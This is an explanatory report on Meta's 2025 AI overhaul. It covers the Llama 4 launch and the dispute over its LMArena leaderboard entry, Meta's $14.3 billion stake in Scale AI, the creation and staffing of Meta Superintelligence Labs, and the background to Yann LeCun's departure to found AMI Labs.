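# Meta's 2025 superintelligence push and Yann LeCun's departure to found AMI Labs

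## What was Meta's AI organisation before June 2025, and why did Zuckerberg want a new one?

Yann LeCun, a French-American computer scientist and one of the founders of modern neural-network research, spent twelve years at Meta, the last seven as its chief AI scientist. In June 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and gathered Meta's AI teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving, and he is now executive chairman of his own company, AMI Labs, in Paris.

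Much of this story concerns large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and Meta's own chatbot. An LLM is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) described such a model as producing one "token" (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the text so far. Models of that time typically had 1 billion to 500 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and had learned from one to two trillion tokens. LeCun doubts that this method can reach human-level intelligence. He works instead on world models, which predict how a situation will change, including as a result of actions, so that a system can plan.

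Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Some developers keep a finished model on their own servers, while others publish its trained parameters so that anyone can run and adapt it. Models published this way are usually called open weights, though Meta and much of the press call them "open source". "Superintelligence" is used more loosely to mean AI that exceeds human ability. In July 2025, Zuckerberg defined it as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way.

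### FAIR and the GenAI group

Before June 2025 Meta had two AI organisations with different jobs. The older was Facebook AI Research (FAIR), a laboratory that Zuckerberg and LeCun set up in December 2013 and that was later renamed Fundamental AI Research. Its mission was to advance the field "through open research for the benefit of all", according to Goldman (2025) in the Fortune article *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say*. Its researchers published their papers and gave away their software, most famously PyTorch, a toolkit for building neural networks that OpenAI and Tesla both adopted. Some of the work was used in Meta's products, for instance to tag photos and detect hate speech, but FAIR's researchers did not have to start from a product. One who left in 2021 told Goldman that he could pitch a project in robotics or speech recognition to his manager "and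 just do it".

The younger organisation, GenAI, was a product group under a vice-president, Ahmad Al-Dahle. It built the later versions of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight LLMs, for use in Meta's apps.

In 2022 Meta moved FAIR into Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, and many researchers left because of the move. When ChatGPT appeared that November, Meta looked far behind its rivals. A FAIR team narrowed the gap with the first Llama model in February 2023, but more than half of the Llama paper's 14 authors had left Meta within six months. Goldman cites a report by The Information that many of them left after a fight over computing resources with another Meta research team, whose rival model the company later abandoned. Two of those who left founded Mistral AI, a French competitor. By January 2024, when Meta placed FAIR and GenAI in a single group, a team inside GenAI had taken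 over Llama. FAIR and GenAI remained distinct teams, but a former FAIR leader called the reorganisation a "blow".

### What LeCun did at Meta, and what he did not do

LeCun made his reputation before he joined Meta. At Bell Labs in the late 1980s, he developed convolutional neural networks, which made it practical for computers to read handwriting. *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025) reports that a system built on them at one point processed 10% to 20% of all cheques in the United States. He shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

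LeCun's title of chief AI scientist did not put him in charge of Meta's AI. Dartmouth's short biography, *Yann LeCun*, lists him as founding director of FAIR from 2013 to 2017 and chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025. Reuters says he spent five years in the first role and seven in the second. Others directed FAIR after him, including the Canadian computer scientist Joelle Pineau from 2023, according to ABC News' *Meta's head of AI research stepping down*. Al-Dahle ran GenAI. As chief AI scientist, LeCun did research and reported to the chief product officer, Chris Cox. He led FAIR again for a time in the spring of 2025, while Meta looked for Pineau's successor.

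LeCun had not worked directly on any of the Llama models either, according to his November 2025 post on X, which Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Role in Llama AI Models* (2025) reported. He wrote that about a dozen people at FAIR in Paris made the first one and that GenAI made the second, third and fourth. Since 2018 he had worked on world models, planning, and self-supervised learning from video, in which a network learns from raw footage without human labels.

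The credit for Llama 2 is less settled than that post suggests. Goldman credits Pineau and FAIR with the model and says GenAI took over afterwards. LeCun's March 2024 Harvard slides also list Llama 2 among FAIR's open models. Nobody disputes that GenAI made Llama 4, the model that matters for the events of 2025.

LeCun does claim influence over the decision to give Llama 2 away. In a 2026 talk, reported in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he described weekly debates among Meta's leaders in which he and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, argued hard for release, until Zuckerberg agreed and asked them how to do it. This is his own recollection three years later, but it fits his position as a senior scientist whose opinion counted and who had no authority over the teams doing the work.

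### FAIR in early 2025

On 1 April 2025, Pineau said that she would leave Meta at the end of May, after eight years there (Associated Press, 2025). In a statement to Fortune, she said that exploratory research had strong support at Meta and that the time was right for her personally. She did not cite any failing at FAIR as a reason for leaving.

Former colleagues were more pessimistic. Goldman spoke to seven former Meta employees, several of them from FAIR, and one said the laboratory had been "dying a slow death". They complained that Meta had moved resources from open-ended research to products, and that FAIR got less computing power than the generative AI teams. Meta declined to confirm or deny the claim about computing power. At least eight leading researchers had left FAIR in the previous year.

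By June, Meta had also lost people outside FAIR. *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* (Goldman, 2025) lists three AI researchers who left to found the start-up Yutori; the engineering leader of the PyTorch team; and Boris Cherny, a software engineer who went to Anthropic and created its coding tool, Claude Code.

Some of the seven had left Meta between 2021 and 2023, so they knew FAIR's condition in 2025 only second-hand, and people who have left a laboratory are not a representative sample of opinion about it. Not all of them regretted the change. Erik Meijer, a former Meta engineer whose team the company had laid off in 2022, thought that firms wanting fundamental research should give money to universities, and that it would be "great if FAIR disappears". William Falcon, who did part of his doctoral research at FAIR in 2019, called the turn to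 products a "natural evolution". The departures and the transfer of Llama to another group are facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion.

LeCun replied to Fortune by email that this was "most definitely not the death of FAIR" but "more like a new beginning". He argued that GenAI's existence freed FAIR from product work and let it concentrate on what he called advanced machine intelligence (AMI), meaning machines that understand the physical world, reason, plan, and learn as efficiently as animals and people do. Meta's statement to the magazine used the same phrase for FAIR's direction, so this was company policy as well as LeCun's hope. According to French Tech Journal's account of his 2026 talk, Zuckerberg and Bosworth both backed the AMI work.

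The same talk shows a weakness in the "new beginning". Pineau had led the AMI work inside FAIR, so the programme meant to renew the laboratory was losing its leader in the same weeks that LeCun was defending it.

He later changed his mind about the division of labour too. In April 2025 he said that separating research from products benefited FAIR. By January 2026, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he was complaining to the Financial Times that product teams had passed over FAIR's "really cool stuff" for safe and proven methods, and that a company that works this way falls behind. Both views can be true, because an arrangement that protects researchers from product deadlines also makes it easy for product teams to ignore them.

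### Llama 4

Meta released the first Llama 4 models on Saturday 5 April 2025, four days after Pineau's announcement. The Letter Two's *Meta Launches Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, Open-Weight Multimodal Models* (2025) mentions a report that Meta had delayed the launch several times because the models missed its own technical targets.

The two models, Scout and Maverick, handled images as well as text. Each used a "mixture of experts", a design that splits a network into many parts and runs only a few of them for each token. Maverick had 400 billion parameters and Scout 109 billion, but each used just 17 billion at a time, which keeps the running cost down. A third, far larger model, Behemoth, was still in training.

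The trouble began with Maverick's score on LMArena, a public leaderboard that has no answer key. Visitors type a question, compare replies from two chatbots and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Meta's announcement credited "an experimental chat version" of Maverick with a score of 1417, which put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

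The leaderboard version of Maverick had been chatty and full of emojis, but people who downloaded the public version noticed that it was not, as Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* recounts. On 8 April LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons behind the ranking. According to The Decoder (2025), the Llama 4 entry consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted replies, with frequent emoticons. LMArena's statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers".

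LMArena then ranked the public version below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been on the market for some time. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces a user's post of 11 April that lists it in 32nd place.

Maverick's fall from second place to 32nd mostly measures how much a model can raise its rank by pleasing voters, and is weaker evidence of what Maverick could do. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that voters apply quite different standards and that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models. In independent tests in the first days, the Llama 4 models did respectably on standard tasks but poorly on very long documents. The poor results on long documents were awkward for Meta, which had advertised that Scout could take in ten million tokens at once.

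Meta conceded no wrongdoing. AiNews reports that a spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that the company often tries out variants and that this one was a chat-optimised version. The entry's name on LMArena did contain the word "Experimental", which partly supports Meta, but heise online observes that Meta gave no notice that the result did not apply to the model people could download. Developers also complained that they could not reproduce Meta's results elsewhere, which Al-Dahle attributed to differences between the cloud services hosting the model, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. Even if he is right, this does not explain the LMArena result, because that entry was a different model.

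LeCun contradicted the company in January 2026, telling the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better numbers. The record supports him on LMArena. His wider claim, that the team did the same on other tests, rests on his word. He was senior enough to have heard what happened, but he had no part in building Llama 4, and by then he had left Meta on poor terms with its new AI leadership.

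The leaderboard affair drew attention away from two weaknesses that probably mattered more to Meta's position. One was Behemoth, which Meta had presented as the "teacher" of the smaller Scout and Maverick models, which had learned partly by imitating its outputs. Meta had claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests, but the comparison left out the strongest competitors. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the early Behemoth trailed OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In May The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that Meta was delaying the model because of doubts inside the company about its abilities. Meta never released Behemoth, though training it had taken a great deal of computing. *Llama 4*, a page of technical notes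 by Lockwood, attributes the cancellation to poor performance and reports that the model was trained on 32,000 graphics processors and more than 30 trillion tokens.

Llama 4's other weakness was that it had no reasoning model. The three models that beat it were all reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, and which had pulled ahead in mathematics and programming since late 2024. Beebom's *Meta Releases Llama 4 AI Models* states that Scout and Maverick were not reasoning models. Zuckerberg knew of the gap. At the launch he promised news of a "Llama 4 Reasoning" model, according to Engadget's *Meta introduces Llama 4 with two new AI models available now*, but Meta had not released one when he began building a new laboratory in June. Losing to DeepSeek must have stung especially, because it was a Chinese company that also published its models'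 weights, the kind of release for which Llama was known.

### How Zuckerberg took it

The evidence of Zuckerberg's reaction comes from other people. Bloomberg News reported in June 2025 that he was unhappy with Llama 4 and had begun to involve himself closely in Meta's AI work, recruiting researchers in person. Its sources were anonymous, but they spoke before anyone knew how the reorganisation would turn out.

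The second is LeCun, who is on the record and goes further. "Mark was really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved," he said in the January 2026 interview, as The Decoder quotes it, and Zuckerberg then "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization". LeCun is the only named insider who has linked the benchmark dispute so directly to the overhaul, and his account suits him because it places the failure in the LLM group and leaves FAIR out of it.

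Besides Llama 4's bad launch, Zuckerberg faced older problems that a new model from the same group would not have solved. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, which was hard to justify with models that trailed the field. It had reorganised its generative AI teams several times in two years without catching OpenAI, and it was losing researchers to companies that were ahead of it. Goldman wrote in a June article that declaring a pursuit of superintelligence had become a common way for AI companies to attract talent.

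LeCun's account explains Zuckerberg's choice of remedy better than the general pressures do. Zuckerberg could have given GenAI more money and another year. Instead he put the work under Wang, a 28-year-old outsider who had built a data business but had never run a research laboratory. That choice suggests he had little faith left in the people who had made Llama 4.

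## What did Meta get for nearly $15 billion in Scale AI?

Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, the company Wang had built. Scale sells the human work that other companies need to make large language models, but does not make such models itself.

### What Scale sold, and to whom

Scale began by labelling image data for self-driving cars. Its workers drew boxes around pedestrians and dogs in street photographs so that the cars could better predict what was in front of them (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*). General Motors and Toyota were among its customers.

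LLMs created a second market for Scale. A model learns most of what it knows from text that nobody prepared for training, so it can continue a document but is often bad at answering questions. Its developer therefore also needs people to write examples of good answers and judge which of several answers is best. In "reinforcement learning from human feedback", workers compare a model's answers, and the developer uses their choices to train the model to give answers people prefer. *Inside the rise of Alexandr Wang and Meta’s $14 billion bet* (Goldman and Garfinkle, 2025) reports that Scale ran some of the earliest experiments of this kind with OpenAI in 2019. Scale also sold evaluations of how well models perform.

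Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm was suing Scale over its labour practices, estimated that it had about 60,000 contractors around the world. In 2024 the US Department of Labor opened an investigation into their pay and employment status, which it closed in May 2025.

By 2025 Scale claimed to serve "every leading large language model", including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Google was its largest customer and accounted for about $150 million of its $870 million revenue in 2024, according to Verdict, which cites Reuters. Meta had bought data from Scale since 2019 and had been a small shareholder since May 2024, when Scale announced a $1 billion funding round that valued the company at nearly $14 billion (Scale AI, 2024).

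Competitors could all buy from Scale because it had no leading model of its own and favoured none of theirs. Wang often made this point, telling Fortune in 2024, "We're both neutral across the entire ecosystem." The deal with Meta put that neutrality in doubt.

### Wang before Meta

Wang grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where his parents were physicists at the national laboratory that developed the first atomic bombs. He competed in national mathematics contests and left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology after a year. In 2016, aged 19, he joined the start-up programme Y Combinator with Lucy Guo, a product designer. They had planned a concierge service for doctors, but spent most of the summer looking for another idea and settled on data labelling.

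Guo was Scale's first chief executive. A person familiar with the matter told Goldman and Garfinkle that the founders clashed and that the board sided with Wang, who took over. Guo says Wang proposed the change and she agreed. She left in 2018. In 2021 a funding round that valued Scale at more than $7 billion briefly made Wang, at 24, the world's youngest self-made billionaire.

Former colleagues describe Wang as a talented recruiter and salesman who paid close attention to detail. One recalled daily two-hour meetings that went through every customer account. Wang also built relationships with officials in Washington. In November 2023 he co-hosted a private retreat in Utah where about 100 executives, investors and officials discussed AI and national security. The day after the retreat, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and within 48 hours Wang had declined an approach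 about running OpenAI in the interim. He was well known and well connected, but he had always stressed that he was not a researcher.

### How the deal came about

*A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) summarizes Zuckerberg and Wang's own account of the deal, which they gave on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* in October 2026. In April 2025, soon after the Llama 4 launch, Zuckerberg was asking people for advice and messaged Wang to propose a call. They talked for about 44 minutes. Two days later, Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Its first principle was that Meta needed very good people but not many of them, and its second was to be willing to start from scratch.

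Most of what is known about the negotiations that followed comes from one unnamed person close to them, who spoke to Goldman and Garfinkle. Wang resisted Zuckerberg's first proposal that he join Meta. He wanted Scale's investors to get an immediate and worthwhile return if he left. Meta then proposed a non-voting investment of $5 billion, which grew during May to $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale.

The same person said that Meta would buy at least $500 million of data a year from Scale for five years. The person also said that if Wang left Meta, Meta's shares in Scale would convert at a rate of 1.5, diluting the other owners, including Wang. If each Meta share became one and a half shares, Meta's stake would rise from 49% to about 59%. Neither term appears in Meta's note on the investment.

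The companies announced the deal on 12 June 2025. Wang took a small group of Scale employees to Meta and kept his seat on Scale's board. Jason Droege, the chief strategy officer, became Scale's interim chief executive. Scale's investors got the return Wang had asked for. Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Scale's 'AI Whisperer' Wang to Speed AI Turnaround* (2025) put Wang's cash and equity at more than $5 billion. His co-founder Guo, who had left seven years earlier, received $750 million.

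### What Meta paid

Scale put Meta's investment at $14.3 billion. "Nearly $15 billion" comes from press reports in the days before the announcement, some of which put the price at $14.8 billion. A third figure, $15.1 billion, is the total that Meta had put into "non-marketable equity investments", meaning stakes in companies whose shares do not trade publicly. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, gave that figure on the *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) and said it included Scale "along with other investment activities".

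Meta's (2025) quarterly report to the Securities and Exchange Commission lets readers separate the two. In the first half of 2025, Meta paid $15.21 billion for stakes of this kind and still owed $0.65 billion, for a total of about $15.9 billion. It recorded $13.79 billion of that as its equity in Scale. Almost all of the rest, just under $2 billion, went into other entities the filing does not name.

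The $14.3 billion Scale announced is about $0.5 billion more than the $13.79 billion Meta recorded as equity. Meta wrote that the equity was only part of "the total consideration" and did not break down the rest. Accounting rules can require a buyer to record part of such a payment separately, for instance as staff pay or an advance on services, but which of these applied here is unknown.

Meta's $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale valued the whole company at about $29 billion, roughly twice its May 2024 valuation and 33 times its 2024 revenue. The price was closer to Scale's more recent valuation of $25 billion, set shortly before the deal when it announced a tender offer to let existing shareholders sell their shares.

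The stake in Scale was a large purchase for Meta, but one it could afford. Meta (2025) reported capital expenditure of $17.0 billion for the second quarter of 2025, covering servers, data centres and other equipment, and free cash flow of $8.5 billion. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates after paying for its buildings and equipment, and Meta's figure does not subtract investments in other companies. The stake cost about 1.7 times the quarter's free cash flow and 84% as much as its capital expenditure. Meta could draw on its cash and marketable securities, which fell from $77.8 billion at the end of 2024 to $47.1 billion at the end of June 2025, partly because of the Scale deal and partly because of share buybacks.

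### Why Meta did not buy the whole company

Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, though people often wrongly describe the deal as an acquisition of the company. Meta told its investors that it lacked "significant influence" over Scale's operations and recorded the stake as an investment. Had it bought Scale outright, it would have merged Scale's accounts into its own and almost certainly recorded goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the assets acquired. Meta's goodwill did not change between December 2024 and June 2025, and the company spent only $61 million on acquiring businesses and intangible assets in the second quarter of 2025.

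However, "significant influence" is an accounting test that does not measure how independent Scale is in practice. Scale's chairman is a senior Meta executive, and Meta is a large customer.

The best-documented motive for the deal is that Zuckerberg wanted to hire Wang. He said on the podcast that after Llama 4 he was prepared to rebuild the team and needed someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs. Wang's demand on behalf of his investors explains why hiring him meant paying for a large part of Scale, though the only source for that demand is unnamed.

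Outsiders have inferred the legal motives. Goldman pointed out in June 2025 that regulators find it harder to block deals that stop short of acquisition. Microsoft had used a similar structure to hire Mustafa Suleyman from Inflection, Amazon to hire the leaders of Adept, and Google to bring back Noam Shazeer from Character.AI. Under US law, a company that wants to buy a large block of voting shares must first notify the antitrust authorities and wait, usually for 30 days. The authorities can extend the wait to many months by demanding more documents. Buying non-voting shares does not trigger the requirement, although the authorities can still challenge the purchase later.

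A $29 billion takeover would have been awkward to announce in June 2025, because Meta was awaiting a ruling in an antitrust case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sued it in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, arguing that Meta had bought competitors to protect a monopoly. The trial ended in May 2025, and the judge ruled in Meta's favour in November. The deal's structure also allowed Meta to move quickly. It completed the investment in June, about two months after Zuckerberg first called Wang, whereas a full merger review might have kept Wang waiting at Scale while Meta's competitors moved ahead.

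These explanations are plausible but shouldn't be given too much weight. According to news reports that Goldman and Garfinkle cite, Meta also held talks that spring about acquiring the AI search company Perplexity and Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. A company determined above all to avoid merger review would have been very unlikely to hold such talks. Scale also had a commercial reason to stay independent, since Google and OpenAI were unlikely to keep sending work to a subsidiary of Meta.

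### One executive, or data and staff?

Bloomberg presented the purchase as the price of hiring one man, Scale's CEO Alexandr Wang. Nusca (2025), in *Meta invests $14.3 billion in Scale AI, hires CEO Alexandr Wang*, called it "the world's most expensive acqui-hire", a term for buying into a company mainly to get its people. A former Scale manager thought the bet reasonable, because perhaps a handful of people in the world could build the team Zuckerberg wanted and Wang was probably one of them. But one of the Meta researchers he might lead answered "Nope" when Fortune raised the question of whether they would accept him.

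Others thought Meta got more from the deal than just Wang. *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists closer access to Scale among Meta's gains. Some observers suspected a "land grab", in which Meta would secure a major source of training data and deny it to competitors. Ryan Kolln, who runs Scale's competitor Appen, doubted this. He said developers benefit from having several suppliers with different specialities, so a company that tried to corner the market would itself be taking a risk.

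The reported terms suggest that Meta was mainly paying for Wang. Meta was already a Scale customer and could have ordered more data without buying shares. The conversion clause protected it against Wang's departure but no one else's. The deal would have been a poor way to cut competitors off from data, because they could order from other suppliers.

Meta's $14.3 billion bought 49% of Scale as well as Wang, so the amount it overpaid for the shares is a better measure of his cost than the full price. At the tender offer's $25 billion valuation, 49% of Scale would have cost about $12.3 billion, which makes the premium about $2 billion. At the May 2024 valuation, the premium would be closer to $7.5 billion. Scale was probably worth less without Wang and its neutrality, which neither estimate takes into account, so the real premium was probably higher.

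### Scale after the deal

Within days, Google, which had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025, was talking to Scale's competitors about moving the work, Reuters reported. Microsoft was considering something similar. Developers worried that Meta might learn their research priorities and plans, according to Storyboard18. An order for training data can show which skills a company is trying to improve and where its unreleased models still fail.

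OpenAI is a less clear example of this pattern than the headlines suggested. On 19 June, Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, reported that OpenAI was winding down its work with Scale, which had met only a small fraction of its needs. But heise online's *After Meta entry*, also drawing on Reuters, reported that OpenAI had made its decision several months earlier. If so, the Meta deal did not cause OpenAI to leave.

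Meta promised to buy $500 million a year in services from Scale, more than twice what Google had planned to spend. That could have made up for the loss of Google if it came on top of what Meta was already buying. But in July 2025 Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its staff, and admitted that it was not profitable. It blamed excessive hiring and changes in the market.

One of those changes was in the kind of worker developers wanted. Scale had grown by giving simple tasks to a large, cheap workforce, but newer models needed doctors, lawyers and scientists to write and check difficult material. Scale had set up a platform called Outlier to recruit such people. In August 2025, however, the news site TechCrunch cited several unnamed sources who claimed that researchers in TBD Lab, the small group building Meta's new models, thought Scale's data was of low quality and preferred two competitors,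 Surge and Mercor, according to Villpress' copy of the article, *Cracks are forming in Meta’s partnership with Scale AI*. These complaints date from the partnership's first summer, but if they are accurate, they weaken the case that Meta needed Scale for its data. At least one of the executives who had followed Wang, Ruben Mayer, had left Meta after two months, according to OODA Loop's *Cracks are forming in Meta’s partnership with Scale AI*.

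Droege remained interim chief executive for more than a year. In July 2026 Scale AI (2026) announced that Francis deSouza, previously chief operating officer of Google Cloud, would take over on 10 August. He had spent years selling software and computing services to large organisations. Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) took his appointment as a sign that Scale now saw itself as an enterprise AI company. The Next Web's *Scale AI hired a cloud salesman as CEO* reported that Scale's business building AI applications for companies and governments was on course to overtake its data business within 18 months.

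Scale still seeks business from AI developers. When it named Paul Vogel as chief financial officer on 1 December 2026, deSouza spoke of deepening its work with "the world's leading AI labs". But its claims have become more modest, from serving every leading model in 2025 to supporting development at "many of the major frontier labs" by July 2026. *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel* (Estrada, 2026) lists the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic, the US Department of War and Meta as customers. Of these, only Meta, Scale's largest shareholder, develops leading models.

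Meta's stake is hard to value now. Scale's latest confirmed valuation is still the $29 billion that Meta's purchase implied, and Vogel told Estrada that it was too early to think about a public offering.

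## How was Meta Superintelligence Labs organised, staffed and paid for in 2025?

On 30 June 2025, eighteen days after Meta announced the Scale deal, Zuckerberg told employees in a memo that he was setting up Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), which Wang would run, to build "personal superintelligence for everyone". Fortune obtained the memo and published it in full.

### The June memo

MSL took in all of Meta's "foundations, product, and FAIR teams" and added a new lab for the next generation of models. The foundations and product teams were only five weeks old. According to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025), the chief product officer, Chris Cox, had split the generative AI work in two on 27 May. Connor Hayes ran AI products, including the Meta AI assistant. Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel ran AGI Foundations, which was responsible for Llama. (AGI, or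 artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as a person.) Cox had left FAIR out of this split, but Zuckerberg now put it under Wang too.

Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer. Zuckerberg called him "the most impressive founder of his generation", but Goldman (2025) warned in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* that Meta's scientists might not welcome a leader who was not a computer scientist. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-sharing site GitHub, joined to lead AI products and applied research. He knew Wang well, having long been an investor in Scale and co-hosted Wang's 2023 retreat in Utah.

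Zuckerberg said Meta would keep improving its existing models with Llama 4.1 and 4.2, because Llama powered the Meta AI assistant, which had more than a billion monthly users. Meanwhile, a "small, talent-dense" group would start on new models, aiming to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". The Llama work soon became less prominent. Zuckerberg told investors on 30 July that 4.1 and 4.2 were making good progress, but in their prepared remarks three months later, neither he nor his chief financial officer, Susan Li, mentioned Llama.

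The memo does not mention LeCun. That is weak evidence of a snub, because Zuckerberg was introducing newcomers and did not name Al-Dahle, Frenkel or anyone at FAIR either. The only current manager he mentioned was Hayes, who was to work out his future role with Friedman. Still, the memo gave Meta's chief AI scientist no stated role in an organisation that had just absorbed his laboratory. FAIR had also not chosen the new organisation's goal. Fortune (2025) had noted earlier in June that FAIR had never claimed to be pursuing superintelligence, and that LeCun avoided even the term AGI.

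### The eleven recruits

Zuckerberg named eleven researchers and engineers who had just joined and briefly described what each had done. In *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*, Jackson (2025) counted seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, an AI hardware start-up.

| Recruit | Previous employer | Work Zuckerberg credited them with |
|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for reasoning; the o-series models |
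| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | GPT-4o's voice mode; o4-mini |
| Huiwen Chang | OpenAI | GPT-4o's image generation |
| Ji Lin | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and others |
| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | o1-mini, o3, o4-mini and others; post-training |
| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1; perception |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | ChatGPT, GPT-4, o3; synthetic data |
| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | Gemini's pre-training; reasoning in Gemini 2.5 |
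| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | Gemini's post-training, coding and reasoning |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | Inference |
| Johan Schalkwyk | Sesame | Technical lead for Maya, a voice assistant |

Together they covered every stage of producing an LLM: pre-training on text, post-training to make its answers useful, and inference, or running the finished model for users.

Eight of the eleven had worked on reasoning models: Bansal, Bi, Lin, Ren, Yu, Zhao, Rae and Sun. OpenAI's o-series and Gemini 2.5 are reasoning models. Llama 4 had launched without one, and Zuckerberg had evidently hired to fill that gap.

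Several had also built models that handle sound and images. Jones (2025), in *Meta's new hires offer a peek into superintelligence plans*, inferred from their careers that Meta wanted models that could see, speak and reason, to compete with OpenAI's. She found Sun especially interesting because he had built perception systems for the self-driving car company Waymo, and Meta sells glasses with cameras.

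None of the eleven biographies mentions world models, planning, or learning from unlabelled video, the subjects LeCun had worked on since 2018. The closest match is work on Waymo's perception systems. Zuckerberg was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google, so hiring people who had built their models was unsurprising. But it meant that Meta's best-paid new group consisted of specialists in a technology that the company's chief AI scientist thought could not reach human-level intelligence.

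Meta kept hiring after the first eleven. By mid-August it had hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers from competitors, according to a Wall Street Journal count cited in *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* (Glover, 2025). More than 20 came from OpenAI, at least 13 from Google, three each from Apple and Elon Musk's xAI, and two from Anthropic.

### What Zuckerberg meant by superintelligence

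Zuckerberg explained his aim on 30 July, in a letter titled *Personal Superintelligence* and on a call with investors. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight". On the call he defined it as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", but most of the letter describes something more familiar, a personal assistant that knows its users well and helps them reach their goals, create things and be better friends. People would mainly use it through glasses that capture what they see and hear.

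He wrote that others in the industry, whom he did not name, wanted instead to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, leaving people to live "on a dole of its output". Goldman (2025), in *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*, doubted that the new word meant a new mission. Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising, and an assistant that people consult all day would serve that business as its apps do. Mike Proulx, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, disagreed, telling her that Meta was set on building "the best and most powerful AI models, period". Both can be right, since Meta needed a much better model even to improve its assistant.

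Zuckerberg claimed in the letter that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". As an example, he said on the call that teams inside Meta had adapted Llama 4 to build software agents that helped improve the Facebook algorithm, which chooses what users see. He said this was happening "in low volume" and that he was not sure it had contributed much to the quarter's earnings.

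That is AI helping engineers improve a different product. In discussions of superintelligence, self-improvement usually means a model making itself more intelligent, which goes well beyond this. Zuckerberg seemed to have the stronger sense in mind for the future. He called self-improvement a very important area of research because a system meant to be smarter than people could not learn only from them.

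Zuckerberg also hedged on open weights, writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. He told investors that releasing some models might mainly help competitors, because the models were becoming so large that few outsiders could run them. He insisted that his thinking had not changed much and that Meta had never released everything. But within weeks, Glover recounts, The New York Times reported that Wang's team was considering a closed model.

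### How Meta recruited, and what it offered

Before the memo, Zuckerberg was reportedly inviting candidates for a team of about 50 to his homes in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto (Goldman, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem*). Fortune reported that he had also tried to buy Safe Superintelligence and Perplexity, and that both had turned him down. He did hire Daniel Gross, who had run Safe Superintelligence and was Friedman's partner in a venture capital firm. Meta reportedly offered to buy a stake in that firm to attract the two men.

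The best-known figure from the campaign, $100 million, came from Sam Altman of OpenAI, a competitor. He claimed in June that Meta had made offers of that size to OpenAI's staff and had failed to win them over. But four OpenAI researchers had agreed to join Meta by 28 June, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort* (Sternlicht, 2025), and Zuckerberg named seven in a memo two days later.

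The first half became the standard account of Meta's pay, although news outlets described the money differently. Fortune, citing Altman, wrote of signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Goldman, writing on the day of the memo, called the offers "rumored" and described them as compensation, and in August she reported that such packages were typically spread over several years. The difference matters because a signing bonus is paid for joining, while a multi-year package usually consists largely of shares that an employee gives up by leaving early.

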